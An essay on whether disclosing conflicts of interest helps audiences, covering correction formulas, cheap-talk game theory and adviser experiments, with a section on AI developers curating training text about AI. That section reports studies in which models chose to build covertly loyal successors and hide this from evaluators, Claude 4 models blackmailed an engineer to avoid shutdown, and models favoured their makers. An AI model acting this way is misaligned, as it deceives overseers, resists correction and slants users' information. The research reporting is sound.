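# Does disclosing bias and conflicts of interest protect audiences?

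## What disclosure is for, and the case of an assistant trained on curated text about AI

Disclosure means telling an audience about a possible source of bias in the advice or information it is getting. Doctors disclose payments from drug companies, financial advisers disclose commissions, and scientists disclose who funded their work. Disclosure is appealing partly because it forbids nothing. The adviser keeps the income, and the audience learns about it and has to correct for any bias itself.

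Most disclosures concern a conflict of interest, a situation where an adviser's own interest could pull advice away from what serves the recipient. An adviser is anyone who gives advice or information, and the recipient is whoever gets it and must judge it. Suppose a patient asks whether to switch to a new blood-pressure drug, and the doctor earns speaking fees from its maker. The doctor has a conflict of interest even if the answer is honest and the drug is the best one available, because the conflict depends on the doctor's situation, not the answer.

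Slant is a systematic lean of answers or content in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. If the doctor recommends the sponsor's drug to more patients than the medical evidence warrants, the advice is slanted, even if the doctor believes it. Slant can also arise when no money is involved. A doctor who trained at a hospital that used only the older drug may lean towards it for the rest of their career.

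### From notice to a better decision

Suppose the doctor says, "I should mention that the manufacturer pays me to give talks." This makes the patient safer only if several steps succeed in order. The patient must first notice the disclosure, which is much easier in a quiet consulting room than on the ninth page of a form. They must then understand it as a reason for caution, not as a sign that the company regards this doctor as a leading expert. Next, they must infer the direction and size of the bias. The fee can only favour the sponsor's drug, but it might change one recommendation in fifty or one in three, and the patient has no way to look that up. They must then correct by about the right amount. Finally, the correction must lead to a better decision, such as getting a second opinion when one is useful or choosing the older drug when it is the right one.

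If any step fails, the others don't help. Estimating the size of the bias is probably the hardest step, as the formal account of correction shows, and most disclosures contain nothing that would help with it.

Researchers usually test only part of this chain. Studies of labels often measure awareness by asking whether people saw and remembered the notice. Survey experiments tend to measure trust by asking people to rate how honest or reliable the source seems. Persuasion experiments measure belief, meaning how far an opinion moved. Laboratory games with real money and trials of actual disclosure rules can measure decisions. Only studies that score those decisions against a known right answer, as some do, can show protection directly.

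A fall in trust does not by itself show that a disclosure protected people, though it is a tempting substitute because trust is easy to measure and often falls when people read a disclosure. Suppose the doctor recommends the new drug to 100 patients, and it is the right choice for 70 of them, while the older drug would suit the other 30 better. With no disclosure, all 100 follow the advice and 70 get the right drug. If the doctor discloses the fee and trust collapses, all 100 refuse and take the older drug instead. Only 30 then get the right drug, 40 fewer than before, even though the fall in trust would make the disclosure look very successful.

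Those patients needed discernment, which means discounting slanted or false content more than accurate content. (Discounting is giving a message less weight, or correcting it in the opposite direction, because its source may be biased.) The doctor's remark is a reason to discount, but it doesn't show which 30 patients should do so. The opposite failure is also possible, where a patient trusts the doctor less but takes the drug anyway because saying no to someone's face is uncomfortable.

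### Why a developer would choose what an AI reads about AI

Companies that make AI assistants can use the same remedy. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model. The first and largest stage of building the model is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Developers have always made choices about the text used to train models. Curation means deliberately removing, adding or reweighting that text.

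Text about AI is a special case because the model is learning about the kind of thing it will later be told it is. Public material on the subject is rather dark, including films in which machines turn on their makers, technical papers on how an AI might deceive its trainers, and long arguments about human extinction. A model trained on this material may behave like the AIs it depicts when told "You are an AI assistant". Researchers call this worry self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what the people responsible for the system want.

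Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, whose training text differed in what it contained about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out and replaced by other documents to keep the total at 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and chooses badly (for the third model) or well (for the fourth).

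Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. The instructions required each document to explain why the AI acted as it did and why it did not choose the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The bad option typically offers a practical benefit, such as survival or more resources. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

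| Model | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

*Results from Tice and colleagues. The last column is for models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.*

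Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both brought the rate on the covered questions down to about 4% before post-training, but most of the filter's extra benefit disappeared afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that the examples helped more because they often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, while the filtered model had read almost nothing about such choices.

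Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout its training chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added the bad examples only near the end of training, the models still chose the misaligned action in 42% to 43% of cases after post-training. The effect of such text therefore depends partly on when the model reads it, and nobody has fully explained why.

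The results have other limits. The models were small, the researchers trained only one per condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in a real task. The documents also closely matched many of the test questions. The held-out questions partly answer that objection, though the same AI system wrote both sets of questions from writing on AI safety. Still, a drop from 40% to 6% on situations the documents never covered is large, and average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Those results would give a developer a decent safety reason to curate.

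### Behaviour is not opinion

For a user who wants to know how dangerous AI is, the important question is whether such training also changes what a model says about AI. Tice and colleagues measured choices in scenarios, answers to personality questionnaires and general ability, but they report no test of the models' stated opinions on AI risk. In one related scenario, an AI in charge of content recommendations could nudge the public towards trusting AI and opposing regulation, and the aligned answer is to leave public opinion alone. This tests conduct, so a model could give the aligned answer while holding, or at least expressing, almost any view of the danger.

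An effect on opinions is still plausible, because a model trained on the filtered text would have missed most of the public argument about whether AI is safe. The filter discarded any document that named a leading AI laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or an AI safety group, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also discarded documents that combined a word like "AI" or "robot" with a negative term from a list that included "dangerous", "extinction" and "existential risk". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including an essay on types of AI that ethical developers should avoid and a news report of a public meeting on military uses of AI. Tice and colleagues built the filter as a scientific instrument and made it deliberately broad, and they say that such a crude method is probably unsuitable for real products.

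Adding text to the training data is a milder intervention than removing criticism of AI, because the criticism stays in. The added text could still tilt the balance, since thousands of documents in which an AI considers a betrayal and declines also portray AI as turning out fine. It is unknown whether this would lower a model's estimate of the danger. It might not, because scores on the five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness, barely differed between the models, which suggests that the documents had a fairly narrow effect.

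### A leading laboratory does this already

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described using this kind of training on them. The work in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with the finding that, in fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues came to think that where safety training had left gaps, the model fell back on expectations about AI learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they note that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

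Their remedy was to train models further, after pretraining, on documents that other models had written. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, and others were stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large, well-made set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the gains from the constitution documents persisted through later training by trial and reward.

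This result is somewhat at odds with *Alignment Pretraining*, where general fiction about kindly AIs had very little effect. Tice and colleagues guess that their models may have been too small to draw a lesson from a story and apply it to a crisis. Anthropic's result on larger commercial models is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove it. Kutasov and colleagues also admit that they do not fully understand why training on documents works so well. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, using tests it mostly designed.

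For disclosure, though, the existence of the practice matters more than the exact size of its effect. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also state in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Ordinary commercial products therefore include assistants that learned partly from text their maker commissioned about how AIs behave.

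Anthropic's experiments also come closer to measuring opinion than the work on small models did. Kutasov and colleagues asked their models open-ended questions about values and beliefs, and models that had learned the constitution's contents better gave answers more consistent with it. The fit was imperfect, since models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The questions concerned the model's own character, not the odds of disaster, but the results show that documents of this kind can affect what a model says as well as what it does.

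### Two motives and one question

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, and choices that developers made in post-training. A user who consults several assistants may therefore infer a consensus that does not exist among humans.

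The assistant's developer has two interests in that answer. The first is safety, because if models learn to behave as AI is depicted, better depictions may make a safer model. The second is commercial. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) points out that AI companies seek profit, and so have an incentive to build models that protect the company's reputation. By the same logic, a company that sells AI gains when people think of AI as useful and under control. This commercial motive makes the case a conflict of interest in the full sense. It differs from the doctor's conflict because the developer has the stake and chooses the text, but the assistant gives the advice.

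There is some patchy evidence that models favour their makers. Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were gentler on their own maker than on the others. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism, the estimates ran from 0.15 for xAI down to 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such favouritism. A separate test in *Value Leakage* (2026) found that two GPT models did not favour OpenAI in a forecast about the route to human-level AI, and that a Gemini model leaned slightly against Google. Finke and Casper cannot tell whether the companies caused the favouritism deliberately, accidentally or not at all.

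A model can also be slanted about AI in general when nobody has shown that its training text was deliberately curated. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and business ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the recommendation lists, usually in first place. When the researchers changed only a job's title, from an ordinary one to a matching AI-related one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%, although the real difference in pay between such jobs was under 3%.

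None of this shows that curation has made any assistant understate the danger of AI. The median answer was a 10% chance of humanity's ruin, which is unlikely to help sell an assistant, and Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. It is also debatable which way commercial incentives push. Reassurance helps to sell a product, but a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals may gain from public worry, and describing AI as enormously dangerous also implies that it is enormously powerful.

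That uncertainty makes this case hard for disclosure. Suppose a developer tells users that it selected or supplemented the text from which its assistant learned about AI. A user who then asks how dangerous AI is, and is told "about 10%", has to decide whether the true figure is higher, lower or the same. The patient with the paid doctor at least knew in which direction to adjust. This user knows that the developer intervened for mixed reasons, but no published experiment has measured the size of the effect. Kauk proposes testing whether models would give the same estimates if developers withheld published estimates from training, but this has not yet been done. It is unclear whether the notice would improve the user's judgment of the danger or only reduce their trust in the assistant.

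## How a reader should correct for a disclosed bias, and why correction falls short

Suppose the patient wants to know how many people in 100 the new blood-pressure drug would help. The patient has a rough guess based on how such drugs usually perform, and the doctor then offers a figure. That figure is the truth plus bias from the speaking fees and noise, meaning honest error such as a doctor might make after treating an unusual run of patients. If the patient knew enough about the bias and the noise, there would be one best way to use the doctor's figure.

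### The correction formula

The patient's best estimate is

estimate = p + w × (message − B − p), where w = T / (T + V + N)

Here p is the patient's guess before hearing the doctor, the message is the doctor's figure, and B is the bias the patient expects, positive if the doctor is likely to exaggerate. The patient subtracts B from the message and then moves from p towards the result. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move.

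The weight depends on three variances. A variance is the square of a typical distance from the average, so a variance of 100 means being off by about 10 points. T is the patient's uncertainty about the truth, and it raises the weight because a patient who knows little should listen more. N is the variance of the noise, and V is the patient's uncertainty about the bias, which is large if the fee might have added 2 points or 30. Both N and V reduce the weight. This is the standard statistical rule for combining a prior belief with an imperfect measurement, and it is exact when the truth, the bias and the noise are independent and follow bell curves.

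Suppose p = 50, T = 100 and N = 25, and the drug actually helps 60 people in 100. For simplicity, the noise is zero this time, so an honest doctor says 60 and a slanted one says 70.

| What the patient believes about the bias | Weight w | Estimate after a slanted answer of 70 | Estimate after an honest answer of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none (B = 0, V = 0) | 0.80 | 66 | 58 |
| It is exactly +10 (B = 10, V = 0) | 0.80 | 58 | 50 |
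| It may run either way (B = 0, V = 100) | 0.44 | 58.9 | 54.4 |

An unsuspecting patient who hears 70 ends up at 66, which is too high. A patient who knows that the bias is exactly +10 ends up at 58, the same as after an honest answer. A perfect directional disclosure therefore removes all the harm, but only if the disclosed bias is present in that particular answer. A patient who subtracts 10 from an honest 60 ends up back at 50 and learns nothing from the answer.

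Most real disclosures are vaguer. Suppose the doctor mentions "financial ties to drug companies" without saying whether the company makes this drug or its rival. The patient can't tell which way to correct, and can only give the doctor's answer less weight. After the slanted answer, the patient's estimate is then 58.9, close to the truth. But after the honest answer, it is 54.4 instead of 58, which nearly triples the error. If the doctor leaned the other way and said 50, the patient would stay at 50 with or without the warning.

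An undirected warning therefore leads patients to discount good and bad advice alike. It moves them back towards what they already believed, which helps only when that belief was better than the advice.

Over many questions, an undirected warning still helps when the biases are about as large as it leads people to assume. If doctors have biases of about 10 points in either direction, a patient who ignores the warning is typically off by 9.2 points, and one who heeds it by 7.5. If the doctors are unbiased, heeding the warning raises the typical error from 4.5 points to 6.0. A patient who knew each doctor's exact bias would typically be off by 4.5 points in either case.

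Asking the same doctor repeatedly averages out the noise but not the bias, which is the same each time, so V doesn't shrink. With V at 100, even the average of endlessly many answers should get a weight of only one half.

### Why people under-correct

Nobody expects a patient to do this arithmetic, but the formula helps show where ordinary judgment departs from it. The most basic problem is that the patient doesn't know B. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that discounting properly requires a mental model of how advisers behave when they have a conflict of interest. Someone without such a model doesn't know what to do with a disclosure and may ignore it.

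People who do try to correct tend to correct too little. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number they have just heard and adjust too little away from it. Loewenstein and colleagues expect recipients to anchor on advice even when they know it may be biased, drawing on Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research from the 1970s. An anchored patient starts from the advice and adjusts back, instead of starting from their own guess as the formula does. If the patient subtracts only 4 of the 10 points the fee added, the estimate is 62.8 instead of 58.

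Advice also keeps some of its influence after a correction. The best evidence comes from research on false claims. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering 6,878 people, measured how much of a false belief survived after people had read a correction. The remaining effect was between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. It was larger when people had come up with reasons to support the false claim. A patient who has just heard that a drug works well may similarly recall a neighbour who improved on it, and learning about the doctor's fee doesn't change that memory. The comparison is imperfect because a debunking message declares a claim false after people have absorbed it, whereas a disclosure often comes before the advice and warns only of possible bias. The earlier timing should make correction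 easier, but the vagueness should make it harder.

Many people also don't think the warning applies to them. Patients often accept that payments can sway doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being swayed. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey by Lindsay Hampson and others in which more than 90% of patients had little or no worry about researchers' and institutions' financial ties to drug companies. For such a patient, B and V are both zero, regardless of what is on the form. Patients who take the fee as a sign of professional standing would assume the doctor's figure contains less noise, so under the formula they should give it more weight.

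Loewenstein and colleagues mention research by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt suggesting that people can learn how to respond to a disclosure through many rounds of feedback. But outside a laboratory, a patient rarely finds out what the right answer was. A second opinion is more practical, because the difference between two advisers' recommendations gives some idea of the bias. In an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, people barely discounted a single piece of conflicted advice but gave it less weight when they also had unconflicted advice. The second opinion seemed to help only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each was labelled correctly, and the conflicted one was obviously biased.

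### Why warnings still produce resistance

Two well-established lines of research predict that people will take warnings about bias into account. In consumer research, *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) starts from the fact that people have intuitive theories about what sellers want and which tactics they use, and draw on these theories to cope with persuasion. On this account, a disclosure works by showing people that someone is trying to persuade them. A friend's praise for a pair of running shoes sounds different once the listener learns that the shoe company paid for it.

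Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on telling audiences that a company had paid for content. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising and resist it, and it lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a broader meta-analysis, found that persuasion knowledge, or people's understanding of how marketers try to persuade them, generally makes them cope more actively and judge marketers less favourably, though results varied considerably between studies.

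Coping is broader than correcting, because the consumer's goals in the model may include saving money or ending an awkward conversation as well as reaching an accurate judgment. In these studies, a lower opinion of the shoe brand counts as a successful response even if the shoes are excellent.

Research on forewarning tests the effect of a warning more directly. Researchers tell people that someone is about to try to persuade them, present the message, and then measure their attitudes. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled 17 such studies, in which the message always contradicted what participants already thought. People who had a warning were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who got the same message without one. In seven studies that also had a group with neither warning nor message, people who had both still moved 0.21 standard deviations towards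 the message's position.

The average combines very different results, depending on whether the topic mattered to the participants. Six experiments compared the two cases. In several of them, students heard that their university was planning an unwelcome change, such as compulsory final-year exams, either right away or years later. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic had immediate consequences for the participants, and by 0.01 when it didn't.

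Resistance also seems to require thought. It disappeared in three studies that kept people busy with another task between the warning and the message. It was, if anything, stronger than usual when participants spent the interval writing down their thoughts instead. Wood and Quinn conclude that people who are warned use the time to strengthen their own position and prepare objections. If they are right, a notice will do little for someone who is half paying attention or asking an idle question, as many people are when they read a label or consult an assistant.

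But people who defend their own position move back towards p, their starting belief, whether the message is right or wrong, rather than estimating its bias. The forewarning studies measured attitudes, not accuracy, so they cannot show whether warned people judged better. A warning that said only that the message was meant to persuade produced about as much resistance as one that gave its topic and position, so the response looks more like general resistance than a calculated correction.

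Across 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people had moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear. The shift was greater when they expected an expert, and it largely vanished when experimenters cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn suggest that people concede in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. Asking people for their views straight after a warning can therefore show the opposite of the warning's eventual effect.

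### When the adviser can respond

So far the bias has been fixed, like that of a doctor who trained at a hospital that used only the older drug. An adviser with money at stake might change the advice once the recipient knows about the conflict. Game theorists study such cases by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The founding model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser who knows the truth sends a message to a recipient, who then acts on an estimate. The recipient wants the estimate to be right, while the adviser wants it to be too high by a fixed amount. Each does worse the further the estimate is from what they want. The recipient knows the size and direction of the adviser's bias. The messages are cheap talk, meaning they don't directly affect either party's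 payoff and nobody can verify them.

Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the recipient's estimate to be 10 points too high. If the recipient took the adviser's figure at face value, the adviser would add 10. A recipient who knows this would subtract 10, so the adviser would add 20, and so on. As a result, the adviser can't credibly communicate a precise figure. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, explain that revealing a bias need not improve communication because the recipient's adjustment gives the expert an incentive to exaggerate further.

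A biased adviser can still make a vague statement credibly. With a bias of 10, the adviser can convey at most whether the truth lies below or above 30. The recipient then estimates 15 after hearing "low" and 65 after hearing "high". An adviser who sees a truth of exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 the adviser prefers the lower estimate and above 30 the higher one, so the adviser has no reason to lie about the category. The recipient's typical error is about 18 points, compared with 29 without advice. As the bias grows, the "low" category shrinks, and once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, the category disappears and the advice is worthless. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they repaired it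 and the theorem stands.

The recipient in this model knows the exact size and direction of the bias, which is as much as any disclosure could reveal about it. In the correction formula, that knowledge removed the harm completely. Here it keeps the recipient from being misled on average but can't restore the detail that an honest adviser would have given. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the model to support their view that disclosure would probably work well among perfectly rational people, but I think it only partly supports that view.

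*When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) compares cheap talk from a perfectly informed adviser whose bias is private with cheap talk from one who must reveal it. In many cases, both the adviser and the recipient are better off without disclosure. The clearest case, which *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) summarises, is when the recipient doesn't know which way the adviser leans and the bias is not too large.

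Revealing the direction of an adviser's bias can make the recipient's estimate worse, as the same numbers show. Suppose the adviser wants an estimate either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability, and the recipient can't tell which. If the adviser says 70, the truth is either 60 or 80. These average 70, so the recipient's best response is to accept the figure as it stands. Since the recipient subtracts nothing, the adviser has no reason to exaggerate by more than 10. Apart from some adjustment near the ends of the scale, this arrangement is stable, and the recipient is never off by more than 10 points. If the adviser must reveal the direction, the cycle of subtraction and exaggeration restarts, until he can convey only "low" or "high" (or their mirror image, depending on the direction). This roughly doubles the recipient's typical error and also leaves the recipient's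 estimate further from the one the adviser wanted.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The averaging works only if the two directions of bias are fairly balanced, and Li found in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* that the recipient does better the more balanced they are. They aren't balanced for a patient who already suspects that drug-company money favours new drugs. When the recipient is uncertain only about the size of the bias, disclosure can still be harmful in some versions of the model, because a strongly biased adviser can communicate more precisely when the recipient can't tell him from a mildly biased one.

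Disclosure can have a different effect when advisers can withhold facts but can't lie about them, perhaps because they would lose their licence for lying. Li and Liu find that in this case disclosure helps the recipient if the adviser is always informed, since a recipient who knows the adviser's motive can infer more from silence. Disclosure hurts the recipient when the bias is small and the adviser often knows nothing, because the recipient treats an uninformed adviser's silence as concealment.

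Comparisons are another exception. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that an expert with known motives can always convey something useful about two or more quantities at once. In their example, a news network wants viewers to think two scandals are serious, and one of them especially. It can't credibly call both grave, but it can say something credible about which is worse, because raising viewers' estimate of one means lowering their estimate of the other. By the same reasoning, a paid doctor's ranking of two of the sponsor's drugs may deserve more trust than praise for either.

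Advisers left to disclose their own bias may misstate it. *Communicating Bias*, a draft paper by Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), models an adviser who makes an unverifiable announcement about the size of the bias before learning the truth. A single adviser can't be relied on to announce it truthfully, because either the more biased or the less biased type would gain by posing as the other. When two advisers compete for the job, honest announcements become possible, and in some cases they leave the recipient better off. Secrecy can also do lasting harm. *Bayesian Doublespeak*, by Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), shows that recipients who are unsure of a sender's motives can go on disagreeing about the truth even after an unlimited number of messages.

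How far these models apply depends on whether the adviser adapts. In experiments, some advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a bias, either to offset the correction they expected or because disclosing made them feel entitled to exaggerate. A language model that absorbed a slant from its training text is probably closer to the doctor with the old hospital habits, since it doesn't calculate how much each user will subtract. Its developer could adapt, though, by changing the training text or the disclosure after seeing how users react.

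The models also hold the conflict fixed, but disclosure may help most by leading advisers to avoid conflicts. Loewenstein and colleagues note that advisers have a reason to do so if they expect recipients to discount their advice. They add that in fields such as health and safety warnings, any benefits of disclosure came more often from changes by the firms that had to disclose than from changes by the people reading the notices. If a doctor gives up speaking fees because patients would hear about them, those patients don't have to work out how much the fees might have biased the doctor's advice.

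## Experiments on advisers who must disclose a conflict

The models don't establish what real advisers do once a recipient knows about their conflict. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, in which students guessed the value of jars of coins (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*). Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full design and results.

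Each student was either an adviser or a recipient throughout. The six jars were worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers, who knew that each jar was worth between $10 and $30, examined it closely and wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each recipient. Recipients then saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and wrote their own estimates.

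A recipient earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for a bigger error, and nothing for an error of more than $5. One group of advisers earned pay on the same scale, so they wanted the recipient to be right. The other two groups had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the recipient overshot, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. In one of these groups, recipients knew nothing about the adviser's pay. In the other, a note in large bold type under the advice told them that the adviser's pay depended on how high the recipient's estimate was. Advisers could also earn up to $2 for an accurate private estimate, which gives a fair idea of what they believed.

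| | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of recipient's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Recipient's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

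*Averages from Cain. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.*

Advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested values $4 higher than those whose conflict stayed hidden. The two groups' private estimates were almost the same, so the advisers with a disclosed conflict were exaggerating more, by an average of $7.10 rather than $3.32. Recipients who saw the disclosure departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who didn't, and that difference could be due to chance. Their errors were 30% larger and their earnings about a fifth lower, while their advisers earned more. The increase in errors is statistically significant, but the changes in earnings are borderline.

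Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so some exaggeration brought the advice closer to the truth, and discounting it could make an estimate worse. Recipients whose advisers had a hidden conflict were as accurate as those with honest advisers. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because larger errors in both directions cancelled out. Cain and colleagues therefore also measured errors against the honest advisers' private estimates. On that measure, the typical error was $3.41 with a shared interest, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

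The main experiment in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, replaced the jars with house prices, which people could judge better. It had 261 participants, and each recipient kept the same adviser for four rounds. Adviser and recipient both saw a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house, and the adviser also saw its tax valuation and the prices of similar houses. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out a statement by hand, so the recipient could hardly miss it.

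The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, and advisers in every group privately estimated their value at slightly over $200,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed one suggested about $255,000. This time recipients discounted the advice by about $25,600 after a disclosure, clearly more than the $11,200 they took off without one. But the bias they needed to subtract grew from about $31,000 to $52,000. Recipients who were told of the conflict earned 87 cents per house, compared with $1.37 when it stayed hidden and $1.86 when the adviser's interests matched theirs.

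Practice didn't seem to help in either experiment. In the later rounds, everyone learned the true value of the previous jar or house, but recipients still did no better. There were only a few such rounds, so recipients might still learn with more practice.

### Why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the recipient to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which disclosing the conflict makes advisers feel freer to give biased advice. Most people feel some guilt about misleading a stranger for money, and an adviser may feel less if they think the stranger has been warned.

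If advisers exaggerate strategically, teaching recipients to discount their advice more could backfire, as in the cheap-talk model. If they exaggerate because disclosure makes them feel entitled to, reminding them of their duty to the recipient might help.

The first two studies in the 2011 paper examine these mechanisms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe one of the paper's tasks, in which advisers rated how ethical it would be to give deliberately false advice about the number of jelly beans in a jar. These ratings measure licensing more directly than advice does, because an adviser gains nothing by calling the conduct acceptable. Cain and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms can make advice more biased. Both would have operated in the coin and house experiments, and the results don't show how much each contributed. All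 the advisers were individuals, so it is also unclear whether publishing a disclosure would have the same licensing effect in a company.

### What the replications confirm

In *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest*, Sah (2019) repeated the house-price experiment, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure raised recipients' estimates, made those estimates less accurate or led recipients to discount the advice more. Recipients did earn less with disclosure when Sah combined the original study with the replication. The evidence that advisers exaggerate more is firmer than the evidence on how recipients respond.

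Advisers also gave more biased advice in a different task when their conflict was disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, showed 97 advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them that exactly 409 were filled. Each advised a recipient who saw only nine of the dots. The recipient earned $5 for an answer within 10 of the truth, while the adviser earned $5 if the answer was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. On average, advice was 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when it was disclosed.

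Recipients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and rated it as less honest. Their answers were still 100 dots too high on average, compared with 14 when they did not know about it.

In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated only the recipients' side of the coin experiment, online and with small photographs of jars. Instead of using live advisers, Robertson reused the average suggestions from the 2005 experiment, including the higher ones that came with disclosure. Recipients' errors, measured against the honest advisers' estimates, averaged $3.56 with a shared interest, $4.85 with a hidden conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one, all close to the original results. This supports the finding that recipients don't undo the extra exaggeration. The experiment did not test whether advisers exaggerate, because Robertson built that into the advice.

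Robertson also asked some people to estimate the jars without any advice, and they missed the true value by $11.65 on average. The honest advisers' average private estimate was $2.54 below the average value of the jars, so Robertson concludes that unaided errors were more than four times as large as the experts' errors. That ratio is too high, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the $2.54 but not in the $11.65. The gap is still large, and it explains much of the harm, since recipients who rejected the biased advice had only their own, much less accurate guesses to use instead.

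Robertson therefore expects disclosure to be more useful when the adviser knows little more than the recipient. Stockbrokers are one example, because professionals rarely pick shares that beat a random selection by much. A patient has more to lose by ignoring a surgeon. Disclosure also improved people's estimates when they could consult an unbiased adviser too, although they were poor judges of when they needed one.

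### When disclosure made advice better

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, thought the coin experiment differed from real financial advice because recipients couldn't opt out and advisers risked nothing by misleading them. In their experiment, with 202 students, the recipient was an investor with 100 points, worth $10, who could put any amount into a gamble on a hidden number between 1 and 100. A guess within 10 of the number doubled the investment, and any other guess halved it.

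The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so the best honest suggestion was 38. The actual number was 32. The adviser earned more the higher the investor guessed, but only if the investor put something into the gamble. In half the sessions, investors could choose in advance to punish bad advice. If they then lost money, they paid 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the suggestion was more than 10 away from the number.

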